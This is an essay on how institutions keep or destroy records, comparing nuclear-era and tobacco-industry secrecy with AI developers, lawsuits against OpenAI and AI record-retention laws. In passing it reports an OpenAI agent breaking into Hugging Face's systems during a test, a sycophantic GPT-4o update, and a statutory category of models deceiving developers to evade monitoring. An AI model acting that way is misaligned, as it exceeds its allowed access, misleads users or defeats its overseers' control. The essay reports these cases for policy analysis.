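Secrecy can protect security by keeping an adversary from learning something useful, such as how to build a bomb, or protect an institution by keeping the public, or the people affected, from finding out what it did. For former employees, "claim consciousness" meant realising that they might have a claim. The Committee recommended apologies and compensation for people who had lost the chance to pursue grievances because the government kept information secret to avoid embarrassment or liability.

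Concerns about national security and public relations are not always easy to separate. The Committee could not establish exactly how officials' reasons related to the level of classification they chose, and it allowed that some may have thought public hostility would itself endanger national security. The officials of 1947 did write down their reasons. For the early 1950s, when researchers collected human tissue to measure fallout, the Committee found explicit concern about public relations but had more trouble finding a security rationale written at the time. By 1995 the surviving participants found it hard to reconstruct one. From 1951 presidential orders limited formal classification to national security, but officials kept secrets for other reasons too. Some had already relied on informal requests, telling people that information was unclassified but that they should keep it from the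 press and public. Such requests are less likely than classification stamps to leave evidence in an archive.

AI developers also have both kinds of reason to withhold records. A rival or a criminal could misuse stolen model weights, and detailed results from a test of biological weapons knowledge might help someone build one. Disclosing a tester's overruled objection would usually harm only the company's reputation or its position in court. If a developer wrote down which reason applied each time it withheld a record, a later investigator would not have to rely on the memories of the people who withheld it.

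### A closed report and a destroyed file

On 10 October 1957 workers at Windscale, in north-west England, discovered a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. The fire spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. William Penney, a physicist who had led the development of the British bomb, headed an inquiry that reported by the end of the month. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, withheld Penney's report and issued a shorter account, which partly blamed errors of judgement by the staff. The full report came out in January 1988, under Britain's rule that most public records opened after 30 years.

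Macmillan was trying to persuade the US Congress to share nuclear information with Britain, and he feared that the report would discourage it. His motive therefore mixed the two kinds of secrecy. He wanted the information for national defence, but he feared the report mainly because it would make the British programme look careless. The delay left the reactor's staff under suspicion for 30 years, but Lorna Arnold, a historian at Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, could use Penney's findings in full for her book *Windscale 1957* (1992).

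The CIA's MKULTRA programme, which began in 1953, paid for secret research on controlling human behaviour, including tests of LSD on people who did not know they had taken it. In 1973 Richard Helms, the agency's director, ordered the destruction of its files. CIA staff later found seven boxes of financial papers while answering a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The papers had survived because the CIA had stored them with its budget records. In August 1977 Stansfield Turner, then the director, told the Senate that they covered 149 sub-projects. They were good evidence of whom the CIA had paid and how much, but much poorer evidence of what researchers had done to their subjects.

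Helms's order hurt the agency as well as its victims. In 1995 Michael Warner of the CIA's History Staff reported no evidence that the agency had sponsored radiation experiments. But he acknowledged that MKULTRA had had the authority to conduct them, and that the destruction of its main files had fed speculation about the CIA's role. He wrote that such suspicions "will not fade any time soon". If the CIA did not sponsor radiation experiments, the files Helms had destroyed may have been the best evidence of that.

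Macmillan's decision delayed public access by 30 years, while much of what Helms ordered destroyed is permanently lost. Long closure is a better outcome for an archive than destruction, though 30 years is far too long for most victims. The surviving MKULTRA papers also suggest where to look if an AI developer has deleted its messages. Invoices for computing power, held by an accounts department or a supplier, could show that a training run took place and what it cost, but not why anyone approved it.

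### Historians with security clearances

The AEC also tried to partly remedy the long closure of its records by giving a historian early access. In 1957 it hired Richard Hewlett, whose security clearance let him read its classified files. He and his co-authors wrote three volumes covering 1939 to 1961: *The New World* (1962), *Atomic Shield* (1969) and *Atoms for Peace and War* (1989). The government checked the manuscripts for secrets before publication. Readers got a detailed account of decisions, based on papers that many of them could not have seen for decades, and Hewlett could question officials while they were still alive. The Committee's notes cite the first and third volumes.

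The historians' office was as useful to the Committee as the books. By 1994 the Energy Department's History Division held the only known files of the AEC general manager's office, about 180 cubic feet, and some 100 cubic feet from the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine. The Committee noted that agency histories were among the few records that agencies could find easily. Much of this material was still classified, so the public could not see it.

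The main objection to official historians is that they lack independence. An agency that employs its own historian pays the salary, influences the choice of subject and decides what to declassify. As long as the sources stay secret, outsiders can't check the footnotes. All three of Hewlett's volumes had appeared by the time the Committee began work, yet the government still had no complete and accurate history of its radiation experiments. Hewlett was writing mainly about policy, weapons and reactors, so this gap does not prove that anyone pressured him. But even without pressure, a historian who works from the concerns of an agency's leaders may miss what they preferred not to discuss.

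Readers of Warner's report also have to trust the CIA's historian to some degree, because the Committee had only limited ability to examine CIA files directly. Warner was candid about the destroyed files, and the Committee found no evidence against the report's conclusion.

Outsiders with legal powers are better placed to judge than staff historians. The Assassination Records Review Board, for example, consisted of five private citizens who could require federal agencies to release long-secret files on the Kennedy assassination. But such bodies are usually set up late and last only a few years. A staff historian can collect papers before anyone discards them and learn what the jargon means while the people who used it are still around. An AI developer could sensibly employ one for that work, as long as it did not treat the resulting history as an independent verdict.

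### Public agencies and private companies

The AEC was a federal agency bound by federal records rules, and when the government abolished it, another agency inherited its files. AI developers are private companies outside those rules. If public bodies bound by such rules lost as much as the Committee found, there is little reason to expect better from companies that decide for themselves which records to keep.

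The nuclear programme's contractors are a closer comparison. The Manhattan Project did all its work through contractors or in government laboratories that contractors ran. The University of Chicago ran the laboratory at Oak Ridge first, followed by Monsanto and, by January 1948, Union Carbide. Some of the records the Committee wanted did not belong to the government. Under the regulations cited in the administration's reply, data that a contractor produces for the government become federal records only if the contractor delivers them or the government has legal control of them. A government that buys an AI model might therefore own the test reports it receives, but not the developer's internal arguments about whether the tests were good enough. It could use the contract to ask for access to those arguments.

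Staff and ownership change quickly at AI developers. In May 2024 both leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI left, and the company dissolved the team. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation. The worst damage to the AEC's intelligence files came after the government closed the office that had made them and moved its functions elsewhere. A developer that closes a team could avoid similar damage by naming a new custodian for the team's records before the staff leave.

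The AEC feared a lawsuit and kept its plutonium reports secret, but the reports still existed when the Committee asked for them. A company with the same fear can delete similar records unless a law, a contract or a court order prevents it.

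## What have lawsuits and official inquiries drawn out of companies?

During the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant records, even ones that ruin the other side's case. State and federal agencies can also demand a company's records while they decide whether to sue. Litigants and agencies used these powers to obtain the tobacco industry's files in the 1990s, and they are starting to obtain OpenAI's.

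### From a warning letter to an exhibit

A company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. It owes this duty to the court, not to the opposing party. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), a vague expression of discontent does not trigger the duty.

OpenAI received a much clearer warning in August 2026. In July, during a test, one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states, who are their states' chief legal officers, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They listed eleven kinds of material to preserve, including anything on how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, its internal investigation, earlier similar incidents, and concerns about safeguards for testing. They also warned of "spoliation sanctions", which are penalties for losing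 or destroying evidence. Knowles (2026) pointed out in *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* that nobody had yet sued. The letter could not force OpenAI to hand anything over, but after receiving it, the company could hardly claim that it did not foresee a lawsuit.

A company in that position has to impose a legal hold. It finds out where the relevant records are, tells the staff who have them to keep them, and switches off automatic deletion. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, advises organisations to check regularly that people are complying, and to release the hold when the duty ends so that normal deletion can resume. A hold therefore protects records for one dispute, and a historian who looks for them after the case may find that the company has deleted them.

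In a lawsuit, each side sends the other written requests for documents and questions witnesses under oath in depositions. The *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2020) limit the requests to material relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. A state attorney general who suspects an offence can get similar material before a lawsuit begins with a subpoena, a legally binding demand.

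Alabama served a subpoena on OpenAI later in August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, and several go well beyond the Hugging Face incident. One requires OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The answer could lead investigators to objections that never reached a formal report, though some of those employees may not want OpenAI to name them.

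Some of the instructions would be useful to an archivist. OpenAI must supply its documents in the order in which it kept them, in copies of their original folders, with attachments still attached and a key to any abbreviations. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI has to state who destroyed it, when, how and why. The committee on radiation experiments could rarely get this information from government agencies.

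A company can withhold privileged records, which are mainly confidential exchanges with lawyers about legal advice and papers the company prepares for a lawsuit. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so an engineer cannot make a failed test privileged by emailing the score to a lawyer. Alabama requires OpenAI to list every document it withholds as privileged, with the author, recipients, date and subject. Even if the documents stay private, the list could show that an executive received a memo about a model two days before its launch.

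A judge can also issue a protective order to keep trade secrets or personal details from the public. The opposing lawyers and their experts can usually read the material, but they often have to return or destroy it when the case ends. The public mostly sees only the documents that one side files with the court or uses as trial exhibits, and the judge may seal some of those. A company can therefore hand over millions of pages, of which the public sees only a few hundred.

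California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported, and then sued the company on 16 November 2026. According to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He also argues that nobody knows the full extent of its violations because the company has not been transparent. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack. Discovery could help settle this disagreement, because the state's lawyers could compare those reports with the messages and logs behind them.

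### What a judge can do about missing records

Rule 37(e), which took its present form in December 2015, sets the federal test for punishing the loss of electronic records. A judge must find that a party should have preserved the records because it was in litigation or expected to be, and that it lost them because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them. The rule does not apply if the records can be restored or replaced, for instance from another copy.

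The judge's options then depend on harm and intent. If the loss damages the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the damage, such as letting the jury hear about the missing records, barring the company from using related evidence or making it pay the other side's legal costs. The harshest measures require a finding that the company meant to keep the other side from using the information in the lawsuit. The judge can then presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the company.

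Suppose an AI developer's staff argue about a launch in a chat channel that deletes messages after 30 days. If the messages disappear before anyone could foresee a lawsuit, Rule 37(e) does not apply. If the company receives a letter like Iowa's and leaves the deletion running through carelessness, or even gross negligence, a judge can try to repair the damage but can't presume that the messages were incriminating. But if an executive deletes the channel to keep it from the court, the company could lose the case. *Amended Rule 37(e)* describes a milder outcome in *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, in which an executive had deleted large numbers of emails in bad faith. The court fined Plantronics $3 million and made it pay legal costs.

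Corporate reorganisations create a further difficulty because the rule covers only parties to the lawsuit. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) describes a case in which shareholders sued NTL, which then went bankrupt and split in two. One successor kept the liability for the lawsuit, and the other took the business and all the documents, many of which it lost in a computer upgrade. The court still held the first successor responsible for the loss, partly because the split had left it with a contractual right to see the documents. The ruling helped the shareholders' lawyers but did not recover the lost records.

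Judges can respond quite differently to the same conduct, as they did to Google's handling of its internal chats. Google deleted many of these chats after 24 hours by default, and even when it had a duty to preserve evidence, it left individual employees to decide which conversations to save. In March 2023 Judge James Donato, who was hearing the games company Epic's case over Google's app store, found that Google had intended to deprive its opponents of the evidence. He let the jury infer that the lost chats would have been unfavourable to Google, and that December the jury found for Epic.

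In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He criticised its handling of the chats but did not punish it, because a penalty would not have changed his conclusion. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to sanction Google in a case about online advertising. She thought its conduct might well deserve sanctions, but she had enough other evidence to rule against it.

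Google lost all three cases, at least in large part, so they are a poor guide to a case in which the missing messages were the only good evidence and deleting them would benefit the company. Mehta and Brinkema could leave the question open because Google had kept so much else. If a developer kept very little, a judge might be unable to find either that it had broken the law or that it had meant to hide anything.

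Companies that fear discovery also have a reason to delete records early. A company that destroys records under a routine policy, in good faith and before it expects a lawsuit, faces little risk of sanctions under Rule 37(e). It saves on storage and on lawyers' fees for reading old messages, and it gives future opponents less to quote. But it loses records that its engineers could learn from, and some that might have cleared it. Discovery can only reach records that a company has chosen to keep or that another law required it to keep.

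### The tobacco archive

The tobacco industry kept extensive internal records. In 1994 an anonymous whistleblower copied and leaked a few thousand pages of internal papers from Brown & Williamson, a US cigarette company. One set reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who gave it to the university's library. The company sued to have the papers removed and lost, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

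Brown & Williamson itself released about 4,000 pages to counter the leak. Glantz (2021) recalls in *Tobacco documents* that these pages filled gaps in the first set and made the story worse for the company. The two sets were the basis for five articles published in July 1995 in JAMA, an American medical journal. The documents included a 1963 memo in which Addison Yeaman, the company's general counsel, described nicotine as addictive. In 1994, the heads of the big US tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

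Court cases brought out far more than the leak did. Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield, sued the industry in 1994 and obtained millions of pages in discovery. When the case ended in 1998, Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, insisted that the companies make those pages public, which Glantz describes as a break with precedent. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Litigation Documents*, the companies had to put the documents in two depositories, in Minneapolis and Guildford, England, and keep them open to the public for ten years.

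Later that year, 46 attorneys general signed a broader settlement with the main US companies. According to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in China*, it required the companies to put their documents online and keep adding to them until 2010. A federal judge, Gladys Kessler, later ruled that the companies had violated racketeering law and ordered further disclosure. Medical Xpress' *UCSF to receive tobacco papers, funding to improve public access* (2011) reported that a proposed court order would also require three of them to pay $6.25 million towards free public access online. The UCSF Industry Documents Library says its tobacco collection has 14 million documents.

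Researchers have used the papers to answer questions that the lawsuits never raised. *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco* describes how Kelley Lee and Jeff Collin used the Guildford depository to study cigarette smuggling into China. They compared British American Tobacco's internal sales figures with official figures for legal imports and found that the company was selling far more than China recorded. According to its papers, a quarter of its profits came from trade with China in "transit" cigarettes, a code word for smuggled ones. Minnesota had gone to court over the cost of treating its own smokers, so an archive limited to the documents it used at trial would probably not have contained this evidence.

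*The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* re-examines an industry-backed study of how much second-hand smoke people breathe in 16 American cities. It draws on about 500 internal documents, trial testimony and the study's own published tables, and shows that dividing the results by workplace smoking policy leads to different conclusions from those the industry reported. Someone rechecking a developer's safety evaluation would likewise need both the correspondence, to find out who shaped the test, and results detailed enough to reanalyse.

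The archive still has large gaps because tobacco companies destroyed some papers and continue to withhold others as privileged or confidential. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute…*, a study of how the companies lobbied a scientific committee, lists withheld drafts of their presentations to it. Its authors also concede that documents alone can't prove that the lobbying changed the committee's findings. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* used about 1,000 documents to trace two international bodies through which the companies coordinated their response to public health campaigns. Its authors assume that the surviving papers understate what those bodies did.

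The biggest gap concerns companies that were rarely sued. Japan Tobacco was not part of the 1998 settlements. *Analysis of a tobacco vector* counts 24 lawsuits involving the company by May 2008, compared with 3,329 against British American Tobacco by the end of 2007, and notes that Japan Tobacco has no comparable transparency. An AI archive that depended on lawsuits would have the same bias. It might hold a lot about OpenAI, much less about developers that have faced fewer lawsuits, and almost nothing about companies in China.

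*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, draws on the history of consumer products, including tobacco, to argue that AI developers should publish safety information and that outsiders should be able to verify it. More than 30 years passed between Yeaman's memo and its publication, which supports the report's argument for acting early. The delay is weaker evidence that mandatory reports could replace internal papers, because a company writes a public report for outsiders, while Yeaman was writing for colleagues and had less reason to be careful.

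### What Musk v. Altman made public

The best-known collection of internal papers from an AI developer comes from a dispute between its founders. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026), Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, of betraying OpenAI's mission by taking billions of dollars from Microsoft and turning it into a for-profit business.

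Many of the documents, including emails from OpenAI's founding, became public before the trial opened in April 2026. In May 2015, Altman suggested to Musk that if somebody was going to build human-level AI anyway, it would be better if Google did not get there first. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, told Musk that the company structure under discussion could give him absolute control over human-level AI. Fortune (2026) quotes text messages from February 2023 in which Altman called Musk "my hero" but complained about his public attacks. Musk apologised but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake".

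The file also contains parts of Brockman's private diary. In 2017 he wrote about whether to make OpenAI a for-profit company, whether Musk should be part of it, and his own finances. These entries are better evidence of what he thought at the time than his testimony nine years later, because he wrote them before there was a lawsuit to win. But the public saw them as excerpts chosen by Musk's lawyers. OpenAI complained that the lawyers had left out important context and published longer passages in reply. Readers would need the surrounding pages to judge that complaint, for much the same reason that archivists keep files together.

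Depositions can reveal a document that its author tried to keep private. In October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo criticising Altman's conduct before the board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. He had used a form of disappearing email because he was afraid the memo would leak. Lawyers could still question him about it, and the public transcript now records that the memo existed.

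In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle the central question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Historians will have to interpret the exhibits without a court's findings on that question.

The exhibits reveal much more about control and money than about safety decisions. The founders did regard control as a safety matter, and Sutskever's 2017 email is good evidence that he worried about one person having too much of it. But to prove his claims, Musk needed to show what the founders had promised and who had profited, not which tests a model had failed, who had seen the results or who had approved its release. Someone investigating the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would learn very little from the founders' emails.

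In June 2026 a group of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including "model sycophancy", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Goddard (2026), *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*. By November, the Associated Press reported, at least eight states were suing the company over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice. What OpenAI knew about the model's behaviour before a launch is central to such claims. But the subpoena came more than a year after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update. If the company had no duty to keep staff messages about the launch and deleted them in the meantime, the states may be too late to get them.

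### Strangers' chats and closed files

Discovery can also preserve too much. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs. The publishers suing the company suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to get round newspaper paywalls might be deleting the evidence. The order applied to ordinary free and paid accounts, though not to ChatGPT Enterprise, so it covered conversations about illness, marriage and work from millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

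In November, after the duty to save new logs had ended, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Removing these details reduces the privacy risk but does not eliminate it, because people often describe themselves in what they type. The chats may be the best evidence for a copyright claim, since they show what ChatGPT reproduced. In an inquiry into a launch decision, it would be more useful to preserve the work messages of the few dozen people involved, and doing so would intrude on far fewer strangers.

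Federal investigators can obtain relevant company documents without the public ever seeing them. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Federal law exempts what companies give the FTC under such subpoenas from freedom of information requests, so outsiders may never learn what the documents contain unless the agency sues or publishes its findings.

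Settlements can also keep company documents secret. Most US civil cases settle, usually before a trial has made many exhibits public. A private plaintiff may accept secrecy in return for more money, and the company then gets its documents back or has the other side destroy them. An attorney general has less reason to accept that bargain, and Humphrey refused it in Minnesota. The states now suing OpenAI could likewise demand publication as a condition of settling, but they would have to do so before a protective order required them to return the documents.

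## What must AI developers keep by law?

Discovery cannot recover a record that a company has lawfully deleted. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws for frontier AI developers that each set some retention periods. The three state laws mostly concern what developers publish or report, and require them to keep very little else. The EU's rules require developers to keep more.

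### California's five years

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

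A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 sets no other retention period and does not specify when the five years begin.

This duty covers only material that a developer redacts. A developer that leaves an unfavorable test result out of a summary has not redacted anything, so the clause does not require it to keep the result. The omission might break a separate ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that would be hard to prove if the result no longer existed.

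SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must send the Office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records act, so a journalist or historian cannot obtain them by request. From January 2027, the Office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year.

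Few events would count as critical safety incidents. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably not have qualified. *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan, would drop the requirement of death or injury for stolen weights and loss of control.

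California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report required information, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. These penalties don't cover failing to keep the unredacted information. But the state could fine a developer that promised in its framework to keep launch records for ten years and then didn't.

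### What New York removed

New York's legislature first passed a bill with much stronger rules on records. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have required developers to record the tests they used to assess a model, and the results, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Developers would have had to keep these records, the full safety protocol, and the dates of its revisions for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. They could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation of the section containing these rules, and up to $30 million for later ones.

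Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one very close to SB 53. It removed the duty to keep test records and left only the five-year rule for redacted information. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed failure to retain records as a ground for fines. Summaries of the Act written in 2025 often describe duties that no longer exist.

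The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and these reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can require further reports, including information gathered after an incident. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and renew it every two years or when ownership of a model changes. After a merger, an investigator could use these statements to work out which company probably holds a model's files.

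### Audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Its law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of all materials reasonably needed for the audit. The auditor's report must explain any material departure from the rules and assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. It must also describe the nature of the information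 the auditor reviewed. An investigator could use that description to learn what kinds of records existed at the time, even if the company later deleted them.

The developer must keep the full report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The wording leaves unclear whether "a frontier model" means one that the audit covered or any that the company still offers. The developer must keep other redacted information for five years, as in California.

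The developer may well be the only one holding the evidence. It can stop the auditor from taking notes, making copies or removing papers. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive a redacted report, and the Act gives them no explicit right to the full one. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given California's attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature's summary. California dropped annual audits, among other provisions, when it wrote SB 53, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes.

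Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Skipping the audit can lead to a fine, but losing the audit report is not among the listed violations.

### Ten years in Europe

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. Developers must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must cover training, testing and evaluation results. An annex adds the key design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, which none of the state laws requires.

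Developers must document more about models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) lists the additions: evaluation strategies, tests in which people try to make the model misbehave, and an explanation of how the system's components fit together.

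A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market. This puts a copy of an American company's documentation under European jurisdiction. However, the representative may be the company's own subsidiary, so the copy is not necessarily held by an independent party.

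The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories keep earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, so updates don't erase what the company wrote at launch. They must also keep descriptions of safety evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years, and information about serious incidents for at least five years from the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later.

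The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the three states, it can fine a developer for lacking required documentation or for not supplying it when asked.

The public has no right to see these files. Kierans and colleagues point out that the EU abandoned a proposed directive that would have helped people harmed by high-risk AI systems obtain documentation. A revised product liability directive partly makes up for this. For products sold after 9 December 2026, courts can order a manufacturer, including a software company, to disclose relevant evidence to an injured person with a plausible claim.

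| Law | What the developer must keep | For how long | Who can see the full version | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | Five years | Nobody outside has an express right | $1 million per violation, but not for failing to retain |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Information redacted from published documents | Five years | Nobody outside has an express right | $1 million, then $3 million, but not for failing to retain |
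| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Full audit report; other redacted information | Deployment plus five years; five years | The auditor | $1 million, then $3 million, but not for failing to retain |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Technical documentation and its earlier versions; incident information | Ten years from market release; at least five years | The AI Office and, for technical documentation, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

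### Nuclear plants, drug trials and brokers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's quality rules require plant operators to keep enough records to prove that they did safety-related work properly. An inspection record must show who did the inspection, what they found, whether the result was acceptable and what the operator did about any fault. An operator that changes its plant without asking for a licence amendment must record why it did not need one, and keep the records of the change until the licence ends, which may be decades later. Under a similar rule for AI developers, OpenAI would have had to record who tested the GPT-4o update, what they found and why the company thought it could launch without further checks.

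US rules generally require the sponsor of a drug trial to keep its records for two years after the drug is approved or, if it is not approved, for two years after the trials end and the regulator is notified. The EU requires sponsors to keep the main trial file for at least 25 years after the trial ends. It also requires them to name the people responsible for the archive and document any transfer of the file to a new owner. None of the AI laws has a comparable rule about who takes over a developer's records after a sale.

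Securities brokers come closest to keeping the kind of evidence that AI investigators lack. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep their business communications, including internal memos, for at least three years, so nobody has to decide at the time which messages will matter later. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because staff had discussed business on personal phones and the firm had not kept the messages. The case shows that a regulator can enforce such a rule, but also that staff can easily get round it. Three years would also be too short for many investigations, since papers as revealing as the tobacco industry's can take decades to emerge.

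### Destroying records as a crime

After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded papers about its client Enron, Congress in 2002 made it a crime to destroy or falsify a record to obstruct a federal investigation. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The law applies even if the investigation has not begun, as long as the person destroyed or falsified the record with one in mind. An employee who deleted messages to obstruct the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore go to prison.

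This law punishes individuals as well as companies and, unlike court sanctions for breaking a legal hold, does not depend on a lawsuit. But it does not require anyone to create a record, or stop them from destroying one without guilty intent.

### What Anthropic's listing adds

Anthropic held its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press. US securities law now requires the company to keep books and records that accurately reflect its transactions in reasonable detail. These should show what it paid for computing power and outside testing. A separate rule requires its accountants to keep their own working papers.

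The listing also gives Anthropic a reason to keep evidence about safety. The company must tell investors about its main risks, and its chief executive and finance chief must certify its regular reports. If it describes its safeguards in a way that materially misleads investors, the SEC or shareholders can sue. Internal test results may then be the best evidence for or against the company. It must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors.

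Securities law protects investors, but a failed safety test may matter to the public without affecting the share price. The books-and-records rule covers payments and assets, so it does not require Anthropic to keep a record of an argument among engineers about a launch. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect board minutes and papers. They would learn about a safety dispute only if it had reached the board.

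### Government testers

The US government holds some evidence about AI models, and stricter rules apply to it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, is part of the Commerce Department, so the Federal Records Act requires it to document its decisions adequately. It may destroy records only under a schedule the National Archives has approved. Anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but it can withhold classified material, companies' confidential commercial information and, for up to 25 years, internal deliberations.

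Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the Public Records Act 1958 and the Freedom of Information Act 2000 apply to it. Departments normally transfer the records they select for permanent preservation to the National Archives within 20 years. Exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information received in confidence could keep much of a test report secret until the transfer, and some of it for longer.

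These laws could preserve a second copy of what a developer told its government testers, along with the testers' own findings. They do not cover the company's internal discussions about whether to act on those findings, nor do they apply to private testing groups such as METR.

### Do any of these laws protect dissent?

None of the three state laws requires a developer to keep a record of its internal deliberations, staff objections or rejected options. SB 53 comes closest by requiring large developers to describe how they review risk assessments before deciding to release a model. An investigator could learn the procedure from that description, but not who attended a particular meeting or what they said. Developers must also publish a justification when they materially change their framework, but they need not mention anyone who opposed the change.

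The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to report to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. An investigator would learn much more from these documents than from a redacted framework, but the Code does not specifically require signatories to record dissent or rejected alternatives. A document like Thiokol's fax to NASA, which approved the Challenger launch without mentioning the engineers who had objected, might satisfy much of the Code.

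Whistleblower protections may indirectly preserve a record of some dissent. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to a manager. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee who raised a concern monthly updates, and every quarter they must share the concerns and the company's responses with directors and officers, except those accused of wrongdoing. Those quarterly reports could later show when the board learned of a problem.

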